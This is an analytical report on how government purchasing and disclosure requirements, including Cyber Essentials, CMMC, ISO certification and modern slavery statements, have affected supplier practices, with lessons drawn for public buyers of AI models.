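Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers bidding for certain contracts to have a computer-security certificate. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), a policy note for public buyers, these are mainly contracts in which the supplier handles personal information or runs systems for routine government data. A supplier may instead show that it has equivalent controls. Departments must not ask for the certificate on every contract, because that could drive away small firms.

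The certificate covers five basic controls:

- firewalls
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- limits on who can use which accounts
- protection against malicious software
- prompt security updates

At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a supplier fills in a questionnaire about itself and an outside certification body checks the answers, which costs a small firm £300 to £500 plus tax. This certificate relies mostly on the supplier's own account, because only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes technical tests of the supplier's systems.

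The policy note acknowledges gaps in the certificate. A supplier can limit it to part of its business. The certificate doesn't cover the product the government is buying or a cloud company that stores the data. A firm that neglects its updates can also fall out of compliance long before the yearly renewal. An AI developer could in principle certify its office computers and leave out the servers that hold its models.

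The UK government's *Framework Schedule 9 (Cyber Essentials Scheme)* (2025), a set of contract terms, extends the certification requirement to subcontractors. A supplier must obtain a certificate of the same level from any subcontractor that processes the protected data, and the subcontractor can't start work without one.

The best evidence on results is Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned. It surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. The public mandate clearly led firms to certify. When asked their main reason for first certifying, 35% of holders cited a contractual requirement and 16% cited better security. The number of certificates issued each month rose from about 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

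The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that after ten years fewer than 1% of Britain's eligible organisations held a certificate. That measure is a little harsh, because most of those organisations are tiny and many will never bid for government work. Among organisations with at least 250 staff, the share was 31%.

The certificate has spread beyond the government's own contracts, at least to some extent. In the survey, 15% of holders required their own suppliers to have the certificate and planned to continue, and another 33% were considering requiring it. Holders also reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required them to be certified.

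It is less clear whether the controls spread with the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without certification. The average answer for each control fell between 8.4 and 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. If those answers are accurate, holders would have adopted most of the controls anyway, and the certificate mainly recorded them.

The evaluators suspect that certificate holders rated themselves too favourably, and some interviews support this. One large company said it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their working lives that nobody would have monitored without the scheme. The lighting manufacturer Marl had about 90% of the basic requirements in place before it applied, then discovered further faults when an outsider tested its systems for the Plus certificate.

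### The insurance figure

At the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security. Her main evidence, in the speech published by the UK government, was that certified organisations were 92% less likely than uncertified ones to claim on their insurance. The evaluation gives an earlier figure, from 2022 data, of 80% fewer claims for organisations with the same policy.

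Neither figure shows what certification achieved, because organisations that certify may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose that careful firms make 1 claim a year for every 100 firms, careless firms make 10, and the certificate changes nobody's behaviour. If 95% of certified firms and only 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the certified group will make 1.45 claims a year per 100 firms and the uncertified group 8.2. Certified firms would then make 82% fewer claims, and none of that difference would be due to the certificate.

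These numbers are invented, and they produce the result only with a tenfold gap between careful and careless firms. Much of a gap that large would have to come from real differences in security, quite possibly including the five controls. There is also separate evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which they dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with a smaller share, 69% of 137 weaknesses, and partly dealt with another 29%. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) ranks the speed of installing updates as the second most effective measure.

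So a firm with these controls is probably safer than one without them, but it is unclear how many firms have them because a buyer insisted. The survey can't show this, because Pye Tait Consulting couldn't match the certified and uncertified groups in detail, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations it telephoned took part. Researchers could test this better by following firms that certified only because a new contract required it, and comparing their insurance claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that didn't bid for such a contract.

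Clark also said organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The evaluation the government published the same day provides little support for this claim. Of the certificate holders who answered a question on the subject, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say.

### FedRAMP and the federal market for cloud services

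FedRAMP, the American scheme for cloud security, began in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It was meant to let every agency reuse a single assessment of a cloud service. Agencies lacked the staff to repeat the work, so in practice a cloud company soon needed the authorisation to sell to them. As Tillipman recounts, Congress did not write the programme into law until the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. By then, agencies and cloud companies had treated it as compulsory for years.

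The cloud company usually hires and pays the accredited firm that assesses it, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Agencies have also bypassed the reviews. In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and that one of them was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation.

### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

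Defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, and the Pentagon at first relied largely on their own attestations that they did. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some, for example, did not require strong log-ins or did not fix known weaknesses.

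The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, published in January 2020, had five levels and would have required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered. Contractors objected to the cost, especially for small firms. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let firms at the lowest level, and some at the middle one, continue assessing themselves.

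The requirement began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025, and the first year relied mainly on self-assessment. The rule scheduled a second phase for 10 November 2026, when contracts involving the more sensitive information would generally require an outside assessment. It was to apply in full two years later. Contractors therefore had almost seven years from the announcement of compulsory outside assessments before such assessments were required on a large scale.

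The delay also gave contractors a reason not to invest early, since waiting is the better choice if they expect a rule to be narrowed or postponed. This weakens Tillipman's argument that vendors adjust before a mandate arrives, at least where the practice is expensive and vendors have won concessions before.

### The software form and the False Claims Act

Federal agencies tried a lighter method for ordinary software. After hackers reached several agencies through an update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered new security standards in 2021. From 2024, agencies were to collect a form signed by a senior executive of the software producer, attesting that the company followed secure development practices, such as protecting the systems it uses to build code and checking for known weaknesses. In most cases, nobody outside the company had to verify these claims.

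OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026, less than two years after the final form appeared. It called the process unproven and burdensome, and said the process had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. Calling the process unproven is fair, since nobody had published a measurement of whether software became safer. But the government had also allowed little time to find out, and OMB didn't replace the requirement with a tested alternative.

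A false attestation to the government can be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can be liable if its executive signs without checking. The false statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. An insider who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of what the government recovers.

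The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle such a case. In January 2021 it had reported to the Pentagon a score of 104 for its own computer security, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The whistleblower received $851,000.

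Whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detecting false claims without an inspector, because employees often know what an outside auditor would struggle to find. In AI, for example, a tester may be the only person who knows that a developer skipped a promised test. But the law works best on statements a court can check, such as a claim to have run a named test before release.

### What made some rules spread

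The practices that outlasted the contract or spread beyond it tended to benefit the firms that adopted them. Green buildings earned higher rents, and better hiring methods presumably led to better hires. Firms that signed the software form gained only continued access to federal customers. If the same holds for AI, purchasing requirements will spread protections against model theft fairly easily, because theft hurts the developer. Developers gain much less from testing for harm to strangers, so they may drop those tests as soon as buyers stop asking for them.

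Purchasing rules also had lasting effects when they helped people build skills. California's cities gained architects who knew LEED, and federal contractors, according to Miller, gained better personnel departments. Cyber Essentials has produced more than 900 assessors. A rule that only requires a signed form doesn't train anyone. Independent testing of AI models could face the same deadlock as green building, with few specialists because few customers pay for them, and few customers because there are few specialists to hire. An agency that paid for outside tests every year could provide the first steady demand, and the people it trained could then also work for banks and hospitals.

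Inspection seems to matter more for whether suppliers comply with a rule than for whether the rule spreads. LEED spread to private buildings without any public inspector, and so did the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, which relies on a questionnaire. But it took a visiting tester to find the faults at Marl, and a consultant to find MORSECORP's real score. A buyer that judges schemes only by how many vendors are certified will therefore tend to overrate the ones that are easiest to pass.

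Firms probably also invest more in people and methods when they expect a requirement to last, and the hiring order stood for almost 60 years. An AI requirement that rests on a memo or a single contract clause gives vendors much less reason to make permanent changes. They may do only the paperwork, since that is usually the quickest part to undo.

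## Comparisons of ISO-certified and uncertified firms

The American government dropped its general requirement for the software form before anyone could learn whether it had worked. Large companies have asked their suppliers for ISO certificates for decades, so researchers have had time to compare certified and uncertified firms.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a Geneva-based body of national standards institutions. Its management-system standards include ISO 9001 for quality (part of the ISO 9000 family), ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

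### How a company earns a certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone (ISO, 2017). Certification companies, usually accredited, issue the certificates. A firm seeking certification normally chooses and pays the certification company, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors.

To meet ISO 14001, a plant reviews its environmental practices, writes an action plan, decides who is responsible for what and plans how to correct problems. It may then declare itself that it meets the standard, though ISO strongly encourages an outside audit, according to Potoski and Prakash.

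An outside audit normally has two stages. The auditor first reads the firm's documents to see whether the system exists on paper, then visits to see whether the staff follow it. The firm has to fix any serious gap before it gets the certificate. The auditor comes back about once a year to check parts of the system, and audits all of it again every three years.

Each certificate has a scope statement, which names the activities and places it covers. One certificate can cover several sites, so ISO counts certificates and sites separately. There were 44,486 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 84,166 sites in 2020. As with Cyber Essentials, a firm can leave out part of its business, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to know which parts are covered.

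The certificate covers a firm's procedures, not its results. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) point out in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* that such management standards don't constrain what a firm produces, whether products or pollution. A paint factory that aims to cut solvent waste by 5% and manages only 1% can keep its ISO 14001 certificate if it measured the waste, recorded the shortfall and planned a response. A cleaner factory may have no certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, works the same way.

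### Buyers and the spread of certificates

European firms were the first to seek ISO 9000 certificates in large numbers. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* examines a common account of how the standard then spread. In this account, European firms required certification from their suppliers, including those abroad, and once the standard had entered a country this way, firms that didn't export to Europe adopted it too. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had certificates.

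Adoption by firms with no European customers would be a true spillover, but it is the hardest part of the account to establish. A local firm might copy a successful exporter, or hire consultants who had learned the standard by working for exporters, much as Californian developers could hire architects who had learned LEED on public buildings. But the firm's government or domestic customers might also have asked for the certificate, and worldwide totals don't show which explanation is right.

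Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, and Ford, GM and Toyota announced that they would favour certified plants. King and colleagues examined 7,899 American manufacturing plants and found that those selling to car assemblers were clearly more likely to certify, but found no evidence that these plants were more likely to have a working environmental management system.

The analysis of which plants had a working system covers the period before 1995, and ISO launched the standard in 1996. The finding therefore shows that selling to carmakers hadn't already led plants to manage their pollution better. It can't show whether the carmakers' later demand for certificates improved how plants managed pollution or only spread the certificate.

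King and colleagues also found that plants were more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad, or belonged to the same parent company. Their explanation is that distant buyers lack information, and that a buyer tied to one supplier worries the supplier will stop trying. Pressure from regulators made plants more likely to have a working system, but not consistently more likely to certify, perhaps because inspectors can see the system for themselves.

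Like other distant buyers, an agency buying an AI model is likely to ask for certificates. Some of these will cover practices the vendors already followed. Many American plants had adopted the practices in ISO 14001 before the standard existed, and certification only gave them a way to show it. Such certificates help a buyer choose between suppliers, but a rising number of certificates doesn't prove that the practices are spreading.

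The number has certainly risen. The table combines ISO's figures for 2016 and 2020 with those in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

| Standard | Subject | Certificates, 2016 | Certificates, 2020 | Certificates, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,106,356 | 916,842 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 346,189 | 348,218 | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 33,290 | 44,486 | 96,709 |

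Year-to-year changes in the certificate counts are unreliable. GlobalSTD gives only 837,978 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2023, which would mean a 76% increase in a single year for a decades-old standard. More likely, the count became more complete. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) explains that totals fluctuate because some certifying bodies report one year and not the next. The survey also counts only certificates from bodies accredited by members of the International Accreditation Forum, according to IAF's *2020 ISO survey results published* (2021). ISO/IEC 27001 has probably grown a great deal since 2016, but these figures are not reliable enough to give a precise growth rate.

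### How selection can hide a real benefit

The worry with Cyber Essentials was that careful firms were more eager to certify, which can make a certificate look effective even if it does nothing. The opposite bias is also possible, because badly run plants may seek certificates when regulators or customers press them to improve, which would hide a certificate's real benefits.

In this invented example, certification cuts the time that every plant spends breaking pollution rules by a quarter.

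| | Certified plants | Uncertified plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that are badly run | 50% | 25% |
| Days in breach a year, badly run plants | 75 | 100 |
| Days in breach a year, well-run plants | 15 | 20 |
| Average days in breach a year | 45 | 40 |

Certification reduced the certified plants' average from 60 days a year to 45, which is still 5 days more than the uncertified plants' average. A researcher who knew how well each plant was run could measure this effect correctly by comparing certified and uncertified plants with similar management. But good management is hard to observe, so researchers have to approximate it with what the records contain, such as a plant's size, industry and past violations.

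Following the same plant over time removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as its location. The comparison can still mislead if something else changes when the plant is certified. A new manager might replace leaking equipment and apply for a certificate in the same year, and researchers would then mistake the effect of the new equipment for an effect of certification.

### Clean-air violations at certified plants

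Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants that were large enough to count as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance with clean-air rules. Regulators usually send a warning and go through several more steps before they list a plant.

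Potoski and Prakash used two linked models to deal with selection. The first estimated how likely each plant was to certify, given its size, industry, past violations, inspections and surroundings. The second estimated how much time the plant spent out of compliance, adjusting for unrecorded factors that might affect both certification and compliance.

Certification reduced the time firms spent out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points, so the effect could be large or trivial.

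The simple averages differ much less. Certified plants spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and uncertified plants 12.5%, a gap of four days a year. These averages may be unreliable, because the article also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is inconsistent with an average of 12.5% for the 96% of plants that were uncertified. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical adjustments. The models imply that the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without their certificates, considerably more than other plants.

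King and colleagues found that dirtier plants were more likely to certify to ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash found that plants with more inspections were more likely to join. The usual concern about certification studies, that better firms sign up and make certification look more effective than it is, therefore seems not to apply to ISO 14001 in its early years.

The size of the adjustment is harder to defend because it relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it certifies. Potoski and Prakash argue that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping and don't directly limit how much a plant may emit. But a plant with higher emissions may have more equipment to regulate, and so more ways to break a rule. The result held when they dropped this assumption, but the adjustment then depended on an assumed statistical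 distribution of the unrecorded factors, which is no easier to check.

Another weakness is that a plant certified in late 2001 counted as certified for the whole of 2000 and 2001, so some of the good behaviour came before the certificate. That behaviour may have come from preparing for the audit, in which case certification deserves some credit, or from whatever led the plant to apply. Potoski and Prakash also had no data on other voluntary programmes that the plants had joined.

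They conclude that certification helps past violators more, because the estimated effect was 6.5 points among plants with perfect records. That isn't much evidence, since the difference of 1.2 points is well within the margin of error.

This study measured legal compliance, while Potoski and Prakash's companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. By contrast, an earlier study they cite found no sign that taking part in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management-system programme, had improved members' emissions. Potoski and Prakash suspect, but didn't test, that ISO 14001 did better because of its outside audits. Managers and regulators repeatedly told them that these audits help prevent shirking.

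### Separating the system from the certificate

A firm can have a system for managing its pollution without paying anyone to certify it, so King and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the system from the effect of the certificate.

They first needed a fair measure of pollution, since a large chemical works will always produce more waste than a small bakery. For each industry and year, they estimated how much waste a plant of a given size would produce:

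ln *W* = α + β₁ ln *s* + β₂ (ln *s*)² + ε

Here *W* is the plant's waste, weighted by toxicity, and *s* is its number of employees. The leftover ε is positive if the plant produces more waste than the formula predicts. The plant's environmental performance is −ε/σ, where σ is the typical spread of ε in the industry, so cleaner plants score higher. If σ is 1, a plant that produces twice the predicted waste scores −0.69.

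Certified plants were more likely than others to have a working system. Plants with a working system improved the following year, but the researchers found no significant improvement after certification itself. They compared each plant with its own earlier performance and controlled for permanent differences between plants, which is a stronger way to measure change than comparing one group of plants with another.

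King and colleagues warn that finding no effect doesn't prove there is none, because most plants had held their certificates for only a few years. The link between systems and improvement may also come partly from how the researchers identified systems. They couldn't visit thousands of plants, so they used reports that plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency about production changes that could reduce waste. They counted a plant as having a system if the idea for a change came from a source such as an internal pollution audit or a formal suggestion scheme. The measure therefore counted only plants that were making changes, which are likely to improve, and would miss any system that produced only documents.

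Dirtier plants were more likely to certify, so in the standard's early years, a buyer who chose a certified plant over an uncertified one in the same industry would, on average, have chosen the dirtier plant. When ISO was preparing the standard, some committee members had told the US Congress that certification would identify companies committed to environmental excellence.

King and colleagues see a paradox here. In Spence's theory, a credential identifies good performers only if it isn't worth getting for bad ones. But bad performers have the most to gain from adopting a standard that contains useful practices, so a standard that helps weak firms improve will tend to be a poor way of identifying strong ones. Before an agency requires a certificate, it should decide whether it wants to help AI developers improve or to identify those that are already careful. To identify careful developers,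 it will also need to look at their test results and accident records.

As King and colleagues note, the two studies are compatible because Potoski and Prakash didn't separate the effect of having a management system from the effect of certifying it. The certified plants in their study may have improved because of their management systems, and might have improved just as much without certification. Other researchers who have compared certified and uncertified systems disagree about whether certification adds anything.

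Both studies also cover the first years of ISO 14001, and the kinds of firms that join a scheme can change over time. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), early adopters seem to have mainly wanted more efficient production or help in complying with the law, while more recent ones may care more about legitimacy. If so, a certificate issued in 2001 may have meant more than one issued now.

### The worst polluters

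An average can hide improvement at the plants that pollute most, as Gujarat's pass rate did. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016) estimated the effect of certification separately for American transport-equipment plants with different levels of toxic releases. They found a significant reduction in releases among the top 10%.

They dealt with selection by using an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether a plant certifies but has no other connection with its pollution. The method works well when such a variable exists, because it isolates differences in certification that have nothing to do with how well the plant is run. Such a variable is hard to find because most things that push a plant to certify also give it some other reason to clean up.

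A reduction among the dirtiest plants makes sense because they have cheap improvements left to make, and a review of their practices is more likely to turn up something nobody had noticed. The result also fits the carmakers' approach better than a government's habit of rewarding the best bidders. A customer that wants to reduce total harm should press its worst suppliers to adopt a system, even though this makes the certificate less useful for telling suppliers apart.

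### ISO 9001 and company survival

ISO 9001 is much older and more common than ISO 14001. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. They compared companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that hadn't, and found that the adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards.

The standard may have helped certified companies survive by letting them keep customers who required it or by reducing costly mistakes. But managers who expect their company to close in two years have little reason to pay for a certificate, and matching companies on their records can't fully correct for those private expectations.

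The difference in survival also complicates comparisons of harm, such as injuries to workers. If the worst-run uncertified companies have many accidents and then close, they disappear from the later data, and the uncertified companies that remain are safer than the original group. The certified group still includes some weak companies that survived, so a comparison that ignores the closures understates any benefit of the standard. It could show no difference in injuries even if certification had prevented some.

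### ISO/IEC 27001 and security breaches

Of the three standards, ISO/IEC 27001 is the most relevant to a buyer of AI who wants to know how well a developer protects against theft. Cyber Essentials tests every firm for the same five controls, whereas a firm seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match. Two firms with ISO/IEC 27001 certification may therefore protect their data very differently, and a buyer could learn little about either from an average effect across all certified firms.

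Breaches are also harder to count than pollution. Better monitoring can raise a firm's recorded breaches, much as stronger safety committees seem to have raised minor injury reports in Bangladesh. An uncertified firm may have attackers in its systems for months and report nothing. A breach may also happen in a part of the company that the scope statement excludes, so it isn't evidence of how well the certified system works.

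Following firms that certified only because a customer required it would help researchers compare certified and uncertified firms, as it would for Cyber Essentials. Researchers would also need to count breaches that outsiders can detect, such as stolen records offered for sale, and sort them by whether they fell within the certificate's scope. A simple comparison of reported breaches would need much more caution, whichever group reported fewer.

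### Certificates without working systems

Certified firms differ greatly in how seriously they follow a standard. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, reports that many adopt the standard symbolically and keep it separate from their daily operations.

*Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* cites 2011 research by Aravind and Christmann, which found that certified facilities had no better environmental performance, on average, than uncertified ones. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better. This doesn't prove that careful implementation caused the difference, since well-run facilities may be better at both paperwork and pollution control. Still, an average difference of zero can hide a group of facilities for which the standard may have worked.

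Customers seem to influence how fully ISO-certified firms comply with the standard. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, the penalties they expected and their own capabilities. All of these firms had passed an audit, so the audit alone didn't determine how they behaved afterwards.

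Certificates spread more successfully than they improved results, partly because a certificate is easier to check than the system behind it. A purchasing department can check in a minute whether a supplier has a certificate, and can require one from a thousand suppliers in different countries. Checking whether each supplier's system works takes visits and expertise, which the buyer hoped to avoid by asking for a certificate. Suppliers who expect no further checks can stop working on their systems once they are certified.

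An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million on average to pursue ISO 14001 certification, and plant managers complained about the paperwork. But the paperwork costs careless firms no more than careful ones, so even a high price doesn't keep careless firms from getting certified.

An agency that requires ISO/IEC 42001 from AI developers could ask them what King and colleagues asked factories, which is what the management system has led them to change and where the idea came from. A developer with a working system should be able to name a test it added after an internal review, or a release it delayed because of one. If a developer can produce only its policies and its certificate, it has probably met the standard's formal requirements without changing its practices.

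## What modern slavery statements disclose and what they changed

Modern slavery acts require large companies to publish a yearly account of what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. An agency that asked AI developers for a yearly safety statement would receive much the same kind of attestation, although these acts aren't purchasing requirements.

Modern slavery means exploitation that a person can't refuse or leave because of threats, violence, deception or abuse of power. *AIMS.au* (Bora, St-Charles et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 50 million people were in modern slavery in 2021, 28 million of them in forced labour.

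### Four reporting laws

The table gives the main terms of four laws, leaving out the changes that governments proposed in 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must disclose | Who oversees it | Penalty for not reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2010 | Retailers and manufacturers doing business in the state, with worldwide receipts of at least $100 million | Efforts in five areas, including supplier audits and staff training | State attorney general | A court order to comply; no fine |
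| United Kingdom, 2015 | Businesses with turnover of at least £36 million | The steps they took that year, or that they took none | Home Office | A court order to comply; no fine |
| Australia, 2018 | Organisations with revenue above A$100 million | Seven required topics, including risks, actions and how they judge whether the actions work | Attorney-General's Department | The minister can name them publicly; no fine |
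| Canada, 2023 | Companies listed in Canada, and others active there that meet two of three size tests (C$20 million in assets, C$40 million in revenue, 250 employees) | Similar topics, plus help for families who lose income because of the company's measures | Public Safety Canada | A fine of up to C$250,000 |

The British law requires the least. Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* lets a company either describe its steps against modern slavery or publish "a statement that the organisation has taken no such steps". It lists six topics that a statement "may include", such as the company's policies and the parts of its business most at risk. A retailer with a turnover of £5 billion that had taken no steps could therefore comply by saying so in one sentence, as long as the board approved the statement, a director signed it and the company linked to it from its homepage.

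A company that published no statement risked only an injunction, a court order to comply. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026) that there has never been any enforcement action.

### What the statements contain

Few companies admit that they did nothing, although they are allowed to. *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 statements each from Britain, Australia and Canada. The British and Canadian statements were a random sample from government registers, excluding any longer than 200 sentences. An expert marked which topics each sentence addressed, and a statement counted as covering a topic if at least one sentence addressed it.

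| Topic | UK | Australia | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by the board | 51% | 98% | 52% |
| The company's supply chains | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| The risks it has identified | 55% | 92% | 96% |
| Actions to reduce risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remedies for harm | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| Whether the actions work | 69% | 86% | 84% |

Every company described something it was doing, but nearly half of the British ones never described a risk that the activity was meant to reduce. With only 50 statements, the 55% figure could be off by about 14 points either way, but the gap between Britain and the other two countries is much larger than that. The true British record is probably worse, because the register is voluntary and a company that published no statement couldn't appear in the sample.

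Companies seem to write about what the law specifically requires. Reporting on risks is optional in Britain but required in Australia and Canada. Canada's figure for remedies is similarly high because only Canadian law requires companies to report on families who lose income when a company acts against forced or child labour. An agency that wants AI developers to report failed safety tests should therefore request them explicitly, because a request for "relevant safety information" will mostly produce descriptions of activity.

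Companies can meet the one-sentence standard without revealing much, though. Statements in the British sample contained about eight sentences promising future action for every one that admitted inaction or a lack of evidence. In the Canadian sample, admissions outnumbered promises by more than two to one. The samples are too small to explain the difference, but they show that companies sometimes admit gaps publicly.

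Comparing a company's statements over time can show whether it kept its promises. Freya Dinshaw and other experts read the statements of 92 Australian organisations for the 2022 report *Broken Promises*, which Bora, St-Charles and colleagues summarise. Most of the organisations did not meet the basic reporting requirements, and only a third gave evidence of some form of effective action. More than half of the promises in earlier statements remained unfulfilled in later ones. Checking promises is a better test than counting the topics a statement covers, because a company can't pass it by adding a paragraph. A public buyer could apply this test to AI vendors at little cost by comparing each year's statement with the previous year's promises.

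### Reading 5,731 statements

Companies in Britain, Australia and Canada should publish about 21,000 statements a year in total, but most researchers read only 100 or 200. The AIMS.au dataset was built to help close this gap by training software to find the relevant sentences. It contains 5,731 Australian statements from 2019 to 2023, with more than 800,000 sentences, which paid readers labelled over a year and a half. For the harder topics, two people independently read each of the 4,657 statements shorter than 15 pages, and a third stepped in where they disagreed too much.

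Most of the text in the statements was irrelevant. The most common topic was what the company was doing to reduce risk, but on average only about 20% of a statement's sentences covered it.

Readers also agreed least about which sentences described reducing risk. The agreement score is the number of sentences both readers picked divided by the number that at least one of them picked. It was 0.94 for sentences about consultation within a corporate group but 0.53 for sentences about reducing risk, which is about what two readers would score if they each picked ten sentences and had seven in common. If trained readers working from the same instructions can't agree on whether a sentence describes an action, a company can't be sure what would satisfy a regulator, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company with a vague statement had broken the law.

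Language models also have trouble identifying the relevant sentences in these statements. The best model trained on the human labels scored 0.72 overall, and GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 0.60. The score combines the share of relevant sentences that a model found with the share of its picks that were relevant, and a perfect score is 1. No model scored above 0.56 on sentences about whether a company's actions worked. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but no model can agree with human labels more reliably than the humans agree with one another.

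Governments could probably read every modern slavery statement, although Bora, Arodi and colleagues say that the volume makes large-scale enforcement impractical. They expect 12,000 British statements a year. The longer Australian statements often took a reader more than 45 minutes. At 45 minutes each, the British statements would take 9,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. Even if two people read each one, the work would need only about twelve people, a small team for a national law. This suggests that lack of will has been a bigger obstacle than lack of resources.

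Reading the statements can't show whether they are true, and checking that would take far more work. A reader can establish that a company left out a required topic, contradicted itself or dropped a promise, but not whether the auditors it mentions visited the factory or found hazards such as a locked door. The AIMS.au labels don't separate past actions from future plans, because the researchers counted both as relevant. A reader who scores companies on how free of problems they sound will mark down one that looked for forced labour, found it and reported it.

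### Did suppliers change?

A company could improve its supply chain and still write a poor statement about it, so poor statements don't prove that the laws failed. There is little evidence on the suppliers themselves, and it is mixed.

Australia commissioned John McMillan to review the first three years of its law, and his report reached parliament in May 2023. Kennedy (2023), a lawyer, quotes the review in *Strengthening the fight against modern slavery* as acknowledging a widely shared view that there was "no hard evidence" of meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, presents this as the review's own conclusion in *Australia's Modern Slavery Act*, and describes a box-ticking mentality that was producing "a race to the middle". Three years is a short time to change a global supply chain, and hard evidence was lacking partly because nobody had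 measured the outcome.

British assessments cover a longer period and are at least as critical. The research institute BIICL writes in *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* that section 54 has had little effect on transparency in more than ten years, and that many companies publish poor statements or none. In 2024 a House of Lords committee recommended strengthening the law. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing laws had not kept goods linked to forced labour out of Britain, according to Linklaters' *Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes report on forced labour*. This is a demanding standard for section 54, which never prohibited such goods.

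California's law has the most favourable evidence. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* describes a 2022 study by Guoman She, which found that suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15% and that they broke labour laws less often. The effects were larger when campaign groups were watching the company, more of its investors cared about social issues, or its suppliers operated in countries with a high risk of abuse. She concludes that disclosure can work without government legal action because customers, investors and activists apply pressure.

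The 15% is harder to interpret because some companies in that study dropped bad suppliers and others took on good ones. Suppose eight of a company's ten suppliers score 60 for human rights and the other two score 20, for an average of 52. If the company drops the two worst, the average rises to 60, a 15% improvement, though no worker is better off. The dropped suppliers may reform to win back customers, or they may sell to customers who don't ask about their practices, as Congolese mines did.

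*Mandated Social Disclosure*, a study of 105 retailers, found that their share prices reacted badly when the California law passed, especially for larger companies and those with riskier supply chains, such as clothing and shoe sellers. Investors apparently expected the law to hurt these companies, but they may have been anticipating compliance costs or bad publicity, neither of which necessarily helps workers.

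None of this evidence gives a credible estimate of how many people the reporting laws have kept out of forced labour or freed from it. The closest result is She's, which concerns suppliers' performance under one American state's law. Applying the 15% figure to Britain would be a mistake, because the law there prescribes no format and companies are harder to compare.

### What defenders of the reporting laws can claim

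Supporters argue that a reporting law changes how a company works internally. Directors must approve the statement, so they have to discuss forced labour at least once a year. The company also has to train its buyers and find out who its suppliers are. Even Baker McKenzie, in a critical account, accepts that there has been a cultural change in Australian business. *The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act*, an early description of that law, reports that companies moved quickly to update how they audited supplier factories.

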